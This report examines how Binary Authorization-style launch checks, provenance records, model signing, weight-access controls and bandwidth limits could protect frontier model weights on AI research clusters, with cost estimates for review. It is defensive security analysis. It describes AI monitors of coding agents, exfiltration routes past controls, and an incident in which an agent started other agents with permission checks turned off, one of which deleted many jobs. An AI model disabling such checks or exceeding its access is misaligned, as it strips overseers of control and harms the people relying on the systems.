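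An AI that reviews another AI's code can read every line of a large change at any hour, and it doesn't approve changes as a favour. But if both are copies of the same model, they may well miss the same flaws. Also, anyone who can change the reviewer's instructions without anyone else's approval can, in effect, approve code by themselves.

SLSA partly allows this arrangement. An organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review. SLSA's examples are tools that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which proposes updates to dependencies. Yet SLSA's list of threats recommends removing such exemptions and having two people review even robots' changes. A company could apparently exempt a coding agent and still claim the highest level, though it would have to argue that the agent qualifies as a trusted robot.

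It would be difficult to argue that a coding agent qualifies as a trusted robot. A trusted robot works only in explicitly defined situations, and no single person is allowed to have influence over its identity or code. A coding agent also acts on its instructions and on text it reads while working, so one person may be able to steer it without changing its identity or code. SLSA also suggests asking whether the robot's own code went through two-person review, but much of an agent's behaviour comes from its model weights, which nobody wrote or can review line by line.

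LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, has proposed a stricter policy. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* would ban agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and review tools that post comments no human has checked. Contributors could still use an AI reviewer if a person stayed involved, and would have to label work with a lot of AI-generated material. A company could likewise have an AI read each change before two people do, which would help tired reviewers without letting anyone approve their own code.

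## Why does machine learning research fit the rule badly?

Google exempts some machine learning work from the review that BAB normally enforces. In its May 2024 document, Google writes that a few cases "do not lend themselves well to human code reviews before deployment", and names high-frequency data analysis and the iterative development of machine learning code. It says it has "alternative controls" that make up for the missing review.

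Google doesn't describe those controls, say which teams use them, or say whether they cover jobs that read model weights. Lees and Chuvakin don't mention the exception in their 2025 article. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain how Google signs models and records their origins, but don't present either practice as a substitute for code review. Other AI developers therefore can't copy Google's solution or judge whether it works.

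The exception concerns human review before deployment, and Google doesn't say that research code is also exempt from verifiable builds, service identities or logging. Some research jobs may still have to meet a policy that requires auditable code, but that is a guess.

### Code that changes faster than people can review it

An engineer may run a new version of mail-search for weeks, whereas a researcher edits some training code, runs it, looks at the result and edits it again, often throwing the change away. *XManager* (Andrew Chen, 2022) presents a DeepMind tool for launching experiments, which can send jobs to Borg among other systems. Chen writes that code, software dependencies and settings keep changing in research, and argues that production tools are too slow and laborious to set up for such work. In his worked example, which runs on Google's public cloud, the tool packages whatever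 is in the researcher's current folder. A policy that requires submitted code is meant to block such working copies.

AI agents shorten the cycle further. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits a training script, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the model improved. turab45, in *karpathy/autoresearch*, puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. If a colleague spent ten minutes reviewing each edit, one night's work would take about 17 hours to approve, including the edits the agent later discarded. If the agent had to wait 30 minutes for each approval, it could run only 13 experiments in an eight-hour night instead of 96.

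Autoresearch is a small project with no secret weights to protect, but experiments are also increasing at a leading developer. In Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that experiments per researcher in mid-August reached their highest level since it began counting in January 2025, though it did not describe its review rules.

Catching bugs in review matters less when code is short-lived. Finding a bug in mail-search code spares users and future maintainers some trouble, while a bug in a discarded experiment may affect nobody. The security argument for review doesn't weaken in the same way, because a program that runs only once can still copy model weights.

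The rule fits large training runs better. A run that will occupy thousands of chips for two months can wait a day for someone to read its code. The conflict is greatest for the many small jobs that researchers launch before such a run and afterwards to study the model.

### Notebooks have no check-in step

In an interactive notebook, a researcher types a few lines of code into a cell, runs them immediately and sees the result underneath. The program behind the notebook keeps everything loaded so far in memory, so each cell can build on earlier ones. The code never reaches a finished version as a release does, so the researcher has no obvious moment to send it for review.

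Suppose a researcher launches a notebook at 9 a.m. from a reviewed image, loads a model's weights and runs 60 cells by evening. BAB makes one decision, at launch, about the notebook software. All 60 cells then run under the job's identity. Reviewed programs that run other people's scripts pose the same problem, but here the script doesn't exist yet when the job starts. The saved notebook may not show what ran, because the researcher can change or delete a cell after running it.

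Google doesn't define "high-frequency data analysis", but it presumably means similar work, in which an analyst reads one answer and immediately writes the next query.

### A second person for every learning rate

Researchers keep changing hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training, even when the code stays the same. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each training step moves the weights. Researchers often pass such values on the command line. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, shows its cluster users how to submit the same script with a learning rate of 0.1, then with 0.5, then with a different hyperparameter. In Andrew Chen's example, XManager combines two learning rates with two batch sizes and launches four jobs, each with its own arguments.

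BAB's default policy covers command-line values, so Mila's three commands could need three approvals. Researchers could reduce the number of approvals by submitting a grid of values as one file. A single approval could then cover the 625 jobs needed to test every combination of four hyperparameters with five values each. But if the results of one round determine the values for the next, every round needs another approval.

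Most of these approvals would do little for security. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 may ruin a model, but it won't send the model anywhere. The same command line may name the folder where the job saves the weights, and changing that folder could send them to the wrong place. BAB's default policy treats both values alike. This adds little work for a production service whose settings rarely change, but a great deal for research.

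### Experiments that need the weights

BAB's looser rules for jobs without sensitive data do allow some experiments, such as training a small model from scratch on public text or testing mail search on invented mailboxes.

Much research on frontier models has no equivalent of the invented mailbox. Fine-tuning, which adapts a model by training it further, starts from the existing weights. To test a model for dangerous abilities or study how it works inside, researchers usually have to run that model, because a smaller one may behave differently. These jobs run code that changes by the hour and also need access to the company's most valuable files, while BAB's ordinary rules work best when a job has only one of those features.

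Training can also turn a harmless job into a sensitive one. A large run typically starts from random weights, which aren't worth stealing. As it runs, it saves copies of its weights, called checkpoints, so that it can resume after a crash. Weeks later these may be the most valuable files on the cluster, although the job's code and identity haven't changed. If its owners gave it a permissive policy at the start because it read nothing sensitive, they would have to tighten that policy during the run.

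### Training as a kind of build

BAB also depends on knowing where a program came from, and a model's weights raise the same question of origin. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat training as a build, in which the training software, the code that defines the model and the datasets are the sources and dependencies, and the finished model is the package. They consider provenance especially important for models because nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its weights. An expert can at least disassemble the finished file of an ordinary program.

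But training is much less orderly than compiling mail-search. It often consists of improvised steps spread over several systems, with no central script listing them. A build service that handles only the last step can't verify the earlier ones.

Training runs are also long and expensive. An engineer can fix a mistake in a build and start again, but a researcher six weeks into a run will want to keep going. Many training libraries therefore let people add new data or code to a run in progress, which Chaudhuri and colleagues call "sideloading". As in a notebook, new code can then run without a new launch for BAB to check.

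Training is also harder to isolate because it relies on specialised chips, which complicate the sandboxes that build services normally use. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that keeping provenance records out of researchers' control would require standard, reusable training programs that support those chips. A researcher who wants to rewrite the training loop may find such a program too restrictive.

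An auditor also cannot easily check the result by training the model again. Retraining is expensive, and making two runs produce exactly the same weights is much harder than making two builds produce the same program.

Training data adds a problem that most software builds don't have. Datasets are often too large for people to review after every change, and cleaning or copying a dataset can change it without anyone giving it a new version number. A record that names only "web-text" may refer to different data next month. Recording every example would identify the data the model learned from, but it would take far more space and effort.

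In April 2024 Google was starting to sign records that tie each model to the service account that trained it. These records should reveal an insider who later overwrites the weights, but they don't by themselves show what the model was trained on. Google also described the higher SLSA build levels as particularly hard to reach for models.

### Three ways to record what went into a model

Chaudhuri and colleagues advise organisations to begin by giving every model and dataset a unique identifier and never changing a stored version. They then describe three ways to record which models and datasets a job used. In a hypothetical job that illustrates the differences, a researcher fine-tunes a model on an approved dataset called math-v3, and the training script also opens a private file with 2,000 extra examples.

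The first method is to add logging to the libraries that load data and save models. The record then lists the weights and math-v3 under their proper names, provided the script loads them through those libraries. A private file opened with an ordinary Python command is missing from the record, which still looks complete. To close this gap, the company would have to add logging to every way of reading or writing a file.

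The second method is to search the storage systems' logs, which record every file access regardless of which library the script used. The private file will be there, probably among thousands of temporary files and pieces of datasets with unhelpful names. It is hard to work out which entries correspond to which dataset or model. Google was exploring this method in 2024 as an easier supplement to full sandboxing, because it already kept comprehensive logs of data access.

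The third method is to run the job in a sandbox with a manifest that lists everything the job may read and write. The sandbox blocks anything else and records what the job uses. Here the attempt to open the private file fails, and the researcher has to declare the file before trying again. Of the three methods, only this one can stop a job from reading or writing the wrong file. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider it the ideal, but it works only if the organisation requires every workflow to run this way, and they expect full sandboxing of training to be difficult and costly.

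Manifests also have to be accurate. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) notes that declared dependencies are often wrong, and cites earlier research on software builds that found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects. In a strict sandbox, a missing entry stops the job, so the researcher will notice it, but an entry that is too broad causes no error. A researcher tired of failed launches might declare a whole storage folder, and the manifest would then restrict very little.

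### What signatures on models can prove

Since 2024, developers have made more progress on signing finished models than on recording how they made them. Google (2023) had already proposed extending SLSA to machine learning. In April 2025, Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of an open-source library for signing models. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

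The library signs a list of the hashes of the model's files, so anyone who later loads the model can check that the files match. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes the claim that nobody has altered the model from a claim about which process and inputs produced it. The basic signature supports only the first claim. Google likewise says the guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

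If a company signs a model only when it publishes it, it could sign weights that an insider altered after training. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible. For long runs on shared machines, Chaudhuri and colleagues prefer to sign every checkpoint, so that an attacker can't interrupt a run and make it resume from a corrupted checkpoint. But in the library they describe, checkpoint signing was off by default in 2024 because checkpoints can be huge and signing them causes delays.

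Signatures do nothing against theft. A stolen copy of a signed model is identical to the original, so its signature remains valid.

### Attested training, and what Atlas measured

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate closer to BAB. Before a model or dataset enters a training or deployment environment, the gate would check signed claims about its origin, then allow, quarantine or block it. The claims include the version of the training code, the datasets and a hash of the hyperparameters. A learning rate would thus be recorded without anyone approving it first, which suits research better but gives up review by a second person. The paper is a position paper and has no measurements yet.

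Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) built and tested a prototype of *Atlas* at Intel Labs. Atlas runs each stage of a model's development inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of hardware-protected space that Kettle uses for builds. It hashes all of each stage's inputs and outputs, and signs a record with a key from that environment. Each record includes hashes of the records for the stage's inputs, so an auditor can trace a model back through fine-tuning to its original data.

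The prototype added less than 8% to training time in all tests, and storing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. These figures are encouraging for small models, but Spoczynski and colleagues call them preliminary, and they tested only the fine-tuning of BERT, a small language model, and of a program that ranks search results. Verification time grew in proportion to model size. If that held, a trillion-parameter model would take 500 times as long to verify as the two-billion-parameter models behind the ranking program, unless many machines shared the work. Stored results would probably help less with checkpoints, since training keeps changing the weights.

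Atlas also lacks some of what a frontier cluster needs. Support for attesting graphics chips was limited, older job schedulers didn't provide enough information, and training across many protected machines was left for future work. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest that research environments might focus their checks on publication or deployment. That could catch a tampered model before release, but a research job would already have had time to steal the weights.

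Most such systems also share a weakness with BAB's check on notebooks. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing attestation records how the protected environment started, and can miss an attacker who swaps the weights or redirects the program later. The paper's system, EVOLVE, checks the program's memory writes while it runs, except for some that can't reach the protected data, and marks the result as untrustworthy if something outside the requested operation interferes. With EVOLVE, requests took 1.07 times as long on average for simple decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. These figures are for requests to finished models, so the slowdown for training could be quite different.

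*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that doesn't depend on trusted hardware and lets a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. Such proofs have been slow to produce. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite figures of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, a very simple model. At that rate, proving one hour of training would take between three weeks and six months. The proof would also depend on an honest account of the data, because a developer can correctly train a model on the wrong dataset.

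## What do AI developers and security standards require of code that touches model weights?

Most of the controls that Anthropic and OpenAI have described for protecting model weights restrict who can access the weights and where data can go. Neither company lists a check like BAB, in which the cluster refuses to run research code that nobody has reviewed. The closest published requirement is in a draft standard from March 2026, and it would apply only to the machines that work directly with the weights.

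### Two people to open the weights

In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* called for two-party control over every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. No employee would have standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. The post also recommended SLSA, the standard that grew out of BAB, because producing and deploying a model is "almost identical to building software and then deploying it", although that comparison fits a finished model better than it fits research.

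Anthropic announced working controls on access to model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

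This control blocks access, as BAB does, but it authorises a person, whereas BAB authorises a program. If a researcher asks for four hours of access to test a model and a colleague agrees, the colleague has approved the reason but may not have seen any code. During that time, the researcher could run the test or a script that copies the weights. Under BAB, the colleague would have approved the code, but the researcher could then run it at any time without asking again. A company could sensibly use both controls.

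Anthropic doesn't explain how two-party control applies to unattended jobs, such as a training run that reads and writes weights for two months.

### Repositories, builds and laptops

Anthropic's rules on code apply mainly when somebody changes a repository. For repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, the company introduced extra reviews for some changes, named teams as owners of critical parts, and required cryptographic signatures on commits, which are recorded changes to the code. A signature helps show whose key signed the commit, but not whether anyone else read the change.

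Anthropic's model Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. It also helps when an author makes a small update to a change that a reviewer has already approved. SLSA's strictest source level requires a new approval for such an update, so a reviewer may have to reread nearly identical code. Anthropic says Claude adds to the review and doesn't say that it can approve a change alone.

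The company also has a build pipeline that verifies signatures and uses the SLSA framework. The company doesn't state which SLSA level it meets or where it checks the signatures. If the cluster checks them before it starts a job, this could be close to BAB. If only the release process checks them, a researcher could still launch a program that never went through the pipeline.

"Binary allowlisting", another of the ASL-3 controls, has a similar name to Binary Authorization but applies to employees' devices rather than cluster machines. It lets only approved software run on those devices, which blocks much ordinary malware. That makes it harder for an outsider to reach the cluster by taking over a researcher's laptop, but it doesn't control what the researcher may run on the cluster.

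Anthropic's requirements for partners that host its models are in one respect closer to Google's practice. These partners must have code review by more than one person, integrity checks, protections against insiders, and controls on who approves a model's deployment. The requirements cover the partners' environments and don't describe a launch check for Anthropic's own research jobs.

ASL-3 and BAB differ most in whom they are meant to stop. ASL-3 covers criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, but not "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defines the two types of insider by access, not skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process weights, while a sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request it for a limited time. An unskilled researcher who can request access therefore counts as sophisticated. BAB was built largely to stop insiders with this kind of access.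 Two-party control may well stop some of them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 as a whole protects against them.

### What Anthropic has changed since

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped defining its safety levels by fixed lists of required controls, which it found too rigid. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs these levels, took effect in July. It commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections but allows the specific measures to change.

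Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the clearest account of how far code review extends at the company. People review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, which hold most of the nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only "some research code". A Claude model also checks proposed changes for common errors, security holes, and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. Anthropic says this automated check mainly concerns infrastructure, because researchers merge their code into the main codebase less consistently.

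Google's exception for machine learning code is similar. At both companies, review covers shared systems well and quickly changing experiments less well. But BAB can refuse to run unsubmitted code under a protected identity, whereas Anthropic describes a condition for merging code, which doesn't apply to scripts that researchers never merge.

Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to cover the rest. In February, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, produced for more than 90% of employees. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts. In an early test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks, but the test didn't include the filtering step. Like BAB's audit-only mode, this monitoring happens afterwards, so it can't stop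 a quick theft.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's next report, describes an incident in which even the record was missing. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete just its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

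BAB might not have prevented the deletion either. It checks a job at launch, but these agents started one another and issued commands after the work had begun. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees and all use of sensitive clusters.

The August report lists the same ten notable controls on weights as the February one, including two-party approval and allowlisting. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders can't tell where the exceptions are. Sophisticated insiders remain out of scope, along with government hackers who use newly discovered flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet defend against such attackers.

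Some newer measures do hold up work until a person has reviewed it. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in simulated environments and learns from the results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused higher-risk environments for several weeks and kept some paused until someone could review them manually. This review covered a small class of risky experiments, not all research code.

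Anthropic has also set a goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and having AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Complete records would have helped after the deleted-jobs incident, though they would not have stopped it.

### OpenAI's research clusters in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes clusters that run on Kubernetes in Microsoft's cloud. The post is two and a half years old, and OpenAI said at the time that the design would change.

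OpenAI, like Anthropic, required more than one person to approve access to stored weights, and that access expired after a set time. Employees requested it through an internal service called AccessManager, which used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles than the broad ones they might otherwise choose. People could correct its suggestions at the request stage and, where the policy required it, again at approval.

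OpenAI also required more than one person to approve the infrastructure teams' code before anyone could merge it into the deployment branch, the version that OpenAI's automated systems installed. Those systems also reapplied the approved configuration, usually several times a day, which would tend to undo manual changes. The post doesn't extend either practice to the training scripts and experiments that researchers ran on the infrastructure.

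OpenAI checked jobs at admission, as BAB does. OpenAI's Kubernetes policies controlled a container's privileges and network access. They could reject a job that needed control of the whole machine even if its code had been reviewed, and admit an unreviewed script that needed no unusual access. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI added gVisor, software that isolates a container more strongly from its host machine.

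The company wrote that research requires rapid changes, and that it was sometimes "vital to allow exceptions with appropriate compensating controls". It didn't describe those controls or say how often it made exceptions. Google mentions "alternative controls" for machine learning but also omits these details.

### One unreviewed script

The table applies these rules to a hypothetical researcher who has approved access to the weights and launches an unreviewed script on the cluster. The script tries to copy the weights to an outside server.

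| Rule | What it governs | Effect on the script |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: two-party access | People | None, because a colleague has already approved the access |
| Anthropic: review before merging | Repositories | None, if the researcher never merges the script |
| Anthropic: signed builds | Built software | Unclear, because Anthropic doesn't say whether clusters refuse unsigned programs |
| Anthropic: allowlisting | Employees' devices | None on the cluster |
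| Anthropic: bandwidth limits | Outgoing data | Slow the copy, and may lead to a block if the traffic looks unusual |
| OpenAI in 2024: admission policies | Jobs | Start the script if it needs no forbidden privileges or network access |
| OpenAI in 2024: approved destinations | Outgoing data | Block the copy unless the server is on the list |
| BAB requiring submitted code | Jobs | Refuses to start the script under the protected identity |

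The two companies' best protection against this script acts on the network, after the script has started. That may be enough to prevent the theft, but it would not stop the script from altering the weights where they are stored. BAB would prevent both by refusing to launch the script.

### RAND's levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels that many discussions of weight security use. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and wrote a benchmark for each level. The levels are recommendations, and RAND notes that the experts sometimes disagreed significantly.

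RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require free access to the weights file. Someone testing a chatbot, for example, needs only its answers, and a program can pass along questions and answers without letting anyone copy the file. RAND includes such restricted interfaces at level 3. They would let researchers run unreviewed code against a model, provided that the code could reach the model only through the interface. This suits experiments that study a model's answers much better than those that change its weights or examine its inner workings.

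RAND's security levels cover the theft of weights but not sabotage, so a developer could reach a high level and still need something like BAB to stop an insider from secretly changing a model.

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with level 4 once AI can automate the work of top research teams. It thinks developers should then be able to show that even the most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, couldn't misuse a model to cause a catastrophe. It also mentions code review as a way to limit a misaligned AI's opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unless its competitors do the same.

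### A draft that bans notebooks beside the weights

Level 5 means security that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt to turn it into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. In the draft, they thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but note that being named doesn't imply endorsement.

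The draft divides a developer's network into two zones, neither of which connects to the internet. Any work that needs direct access to the weights runs in a Weight Enclave, an isolated group of machines in a single building. This work includes training, fine-tuning, inference and research into a model's internal workings. The machines run only programs that the developer has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. The draft prohibits interactive coding in the enclave, so a researcher couldn't load a model into a notebook and run code line by line.

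The larger zone outside the enclaves allows code that hasn't been through full human review. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run many of the experiments there. Each experiment runs on a physical or virtual machine with restricted privileges, which limits the damage it can do. For example, a powerful model inside an enclave could send out a plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside could write the code and run it. If the experiment trains a small new model, it doesn't need the protected weights.

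BAB makes a similar distinction when it lets jobs without sensitive data follow looser rules, but the draft goes further in three respects.

- BAB relies on Borg Prime to refuse a bad job. The draft also requires the AI chips in an enclave to verify the signature on all code they run, so an attacker who controlled the host computer still couldn't give them an unsigned program.
- The draft addresses attacks that combine approved operations. An attacker might use one legitimate operation to gather data and another to export it. The chip's built-in software could accept only approved sequences, or developers could merge small operations into larger ones that they have checked for leaks.
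- Sensitive operations on weights need two authorised people, at least one of whom must hold the highest of five clearance levels. BAB requires a second person for the code but not for each use of it.

The draft is less specific than Google about who reviews the code. It requires testing and signing but doesn't set a number of reviewers, although its description of code outside the enclaves implies that code inside them has passed a full human review. A signature alone proves only that someone with the signing key approved a program. It includes none of the detail in a BAB provenance record unless the developer adds it.

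The two zones help with experiments that don't need the protected weights. Fine-tuning a frontier model or examining its inner workings still belongs in the enclave, where every version of the code needs testing and a signature. That remains difficult for researchers whose code changes every few minutes.

Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions whether checks on sequences of operations can work for training and whether suitable chips will exist in time. The draft calls for the AI chip itself to enforce memory isolation and code verification, but on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips both depend on security features of the host processor. The draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI.

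Anthropic has begun to test a similar environment. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, though the prototypes did not have matching physical security. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production, and it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

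### Limiting how fast data can leave

The requirement that least resembles BAB is a limit on outgoing data, which takes advantage of the large size of the weights. The limit applies whether or not anyone reviewed the program sending the data, so it can protect against a malicious program that passed review or one that a researcher has just written.

The hypothetical trillion-parameter model described earlier has 2 terabytes of weights. Dividing that size by the speed of the connection gives the shortest time in which someone could copy them out:

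| Outgoing limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

Even the slowest of these connections could carry roughly 20,000 words of plain text a second, so one enclave could still send out a lot of useful work. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need only a quarter of the time to steal them, so a developer would have to allow for compression when setting the limit.

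In 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data rates preliminary. It explained that unusual traffic could reveal a theft in progress, which its systems could then block, and that it hoped eventually to set the limits low enough to make copying the weights undetected very difficult. This approach depends on both the limits and detection. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce a fixed maximum rate, so that theft would take impractically long even if nobody noticed it. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to use encrypted physical media. OpenAI's 2024 approach restricted where data could go instead of how fast, so its protection depended on the approved destinations being safe.

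Bandwidth limits do little to protect small secrets. At 1 megabit per second, 2,000 pages of stolen documents, or 6 megabytes of text, would leave in 48 seconds. Bandwidth limits also can't stop a program from damaging a model inside the cluster. To prevent either, a developer still has to control which programs run and what they can read or change.

### The European Code of Practice

Under the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers should authorise only the software and people that need access to unreleased weights, and should review the software interfaces to those weights for security flaws. Authorising software as well as people is closer to BAB than restricting employee access alone, although a list of approved tools needn't involve checking each job's origin. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published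 a template for the safety framework that developers write under the Code of Practice, with separate headings for security measures and their effectiveness.

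## What would a similar rule look like on a frontier research cluster, and what would it cost?

No frontier AI developer has published a rule like BAB for its research code, so any design for one is an inference from Google's system. Most of that system takes little of researchers' time, because software can copy a program, build it and check its origin automatically. Most of the added time comes from having a second person review the code. A research version could apply the automatic steps to every job and require human review only for new code that can read frontier weights or send data out of the cluster. The time this adds would depend mainly on how many jobs need review.

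### Rules for the identity instead of the researcher

Under BAB, the rules for a job depend on its service identity. A research cluster could work the same way if only certain service identities, and no personal accounts, could read frontier weights. Suppose a company creates an identity called weights-lab, which can read its best model, and another called scratch, which can't. A researcher could train a small model on public text under scratch without code review. If the same researcher rewrote part of a script that fine-tunes the best model, that job would have to run under weights-lab, so a colleague would have to read the new code first.

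If the rules followed the researcher, the company would have to review either everything this person ran, including the small model, or nothing.

New weights need protection too. A fine-tuned copy of the best model is about as valuable as the original, so jobs under weights-lab should be able to save models only in storage that scratch jobs can't read. A large training run starts with worthless random weights, but it could use a protected identity from its first day so that nobody has to remember to tighten its policy once the weights become valuable.

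### A saved copy of every program

Like Google, a research company could keep the source of every program for 18 months, whether or not anyone submitted it. The launch tool could copy the researcher's working folder to a store that the researcher can't edit, and a trusted service could build the job from that copy. The cluster would run only jobs built this way. Researchers wouldn't have to tidy their code or submit it to anyone, but investigators could still find out what ran.

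Storing the copies is cheap. If a cluster starts 4,500 jobs a day and each copy adds 5 megabytes of changed files, 18 months of copies take up about 12 terabytes, six times the size of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model's weights. The delay may matter more, because if copying and building add one minute to each job, an agent that runs five-minute experiments can complete 10 an hour instead of 12.

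Notebooks need a different arrangement because researchers write the code after launch. The company could allow them only under scratch and have the notebook software save each cell before running it. Researchers could still query the best model from a notebook through a restricted interface of the kind RAND describes.

### Which launches need a second person

A colleague would have to approve a job in advance if it ran new code and could either read frontier weights or send data out of the cluster. The condition on sending data matters because one job could read the weights and hide pieces of them in a results file for another job to upload.

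Code is new if it differs from what a colleague has already approved, so many launches need no review. For example, a job restarted after a hardware failure runs the same code as before. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes two Meta clusters where the scheduler automatically requeues such jobs under the same job number.

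One approval can also cover many combinations of settings. A colleague might approve the fine-tuning script for any learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.001, any batch size from 8 to 512 and any optimizer (the method for updating the weights) from a short list. The researcher could then use each round's results to choose the next round's values without asking again. The approval should let the researcher vary only settings that are numbers or choices from a list, because a setting that accepts any text could hold a folder name or a piece of code. The output folder would stay fixed.

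Some evidence suggests that such ranges would be useful. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (2021) examined two months of records from a cluster at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute. It looked for batches of single-chip training jobs that one user had submitted within 60 seconds under very similar names. The names usually differed in small ways, such as the learning rate or the optimizer. Similar names don't prove that the code was identical, and a frontier developer's jobs may be more varied.

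The table applies the rule to six invented launches.

| Launch | Access | New code? | Review first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on public text | Neither weights nor outside network | Yes | No |
| Questions to the best model through a restricted interface | Answers only | Yes | No |
| Approved fine-tuning script with a new learning rate inside the range | Reads weights | No | No |
| The same script with a rewritten training loop | Reads weights | Yes | Yes |
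| Automatic restart after a hardware fault | Reads weights | No | No |
| New program that uploads results to a partner | Sends data out | Yes | Yes |

Reviewers would have a narrower task than in ordinary code review. They would only need to judge whether a throwaway experiment could put weights or other secrets in the wrong place, not whether it is elegant or even correct. Choosing reviewers at random would make collusion harder. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues repeats US government guidance that organisations should consider rotating second approvers for the same reason.

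### Rechecking jobs and counting overrides

A research cluster could recheck its running jobs more often than BAB's daily minimum. The clusters that Kokolis and colleagues describe test every machine's hardware every five minutes. Those tests are a different kind of check, but they show that frequent automatic checks are practical at that scale.

It could also stop a job that failed the recheck, since an experiment, unlike mail-search, usually loses only the work done since its last checkpoint when it is stopped. Researchers on Meta's clusters already had to plan for interruptions, because the scheduler could stop a job after two hours to make room for another, and no job could run for more than seven days. For the largest runs, alerting someone on duty would be wiser than stopping the job automatically. Jobs on 4,000 chips made up less than 1% of jobs on these clusters but used 12% of the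 computing resources.

Researchers would still need an emergency override. For jobs under weights-lab, it could require quick approval from a second person, since one launch is enough to steal a model. The company should also count overrides by team to find out where the rule doesn't fit the work. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, predicts that if a security team simply handed everyone a finished high-security system, the system would collapse under a flood of requests from staff who couldn't do anything useful with it.

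### What reviewing 4,500 launches a day would take

Suppose the company has 300 researchers who each launch 15 jobs a day, and a review takes 15 minutes. These figures are invented, but the total of 4,500 launches a day is realistic. The two clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied averaged 7,200 and 4,400 jobs a day.

| Share of launches that need review | Reviews a day | Total reviewing time | Time per researcher |
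|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 135 | 34 hours | 7 minutes |
| 10% | 450 | 113 hours | 23 minutes |
| 20% | 900 | 225 hours | 45 minutes |
| 100% | 4,500 | 1,125 hours | 3 hours 45 minutes |

Reviewing every launch would take nearly half of each researcher's working day. Reviewing only the 3% of launches that run new code on frontier weights would take about as much of the day as a coffee break. Also reviewing programs that send data out would add some time, but probably not much if most teams used the same approved export tool.

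The share matters because the other figures are harder to change. A company can't expect reviewers to notice a disguised theft if they have only one minute to read the code, and it doesn't want researchers to run fewer experiments. But it can reduce the share, for example by building an interface that lets an experiment use the best model without reading its weights.

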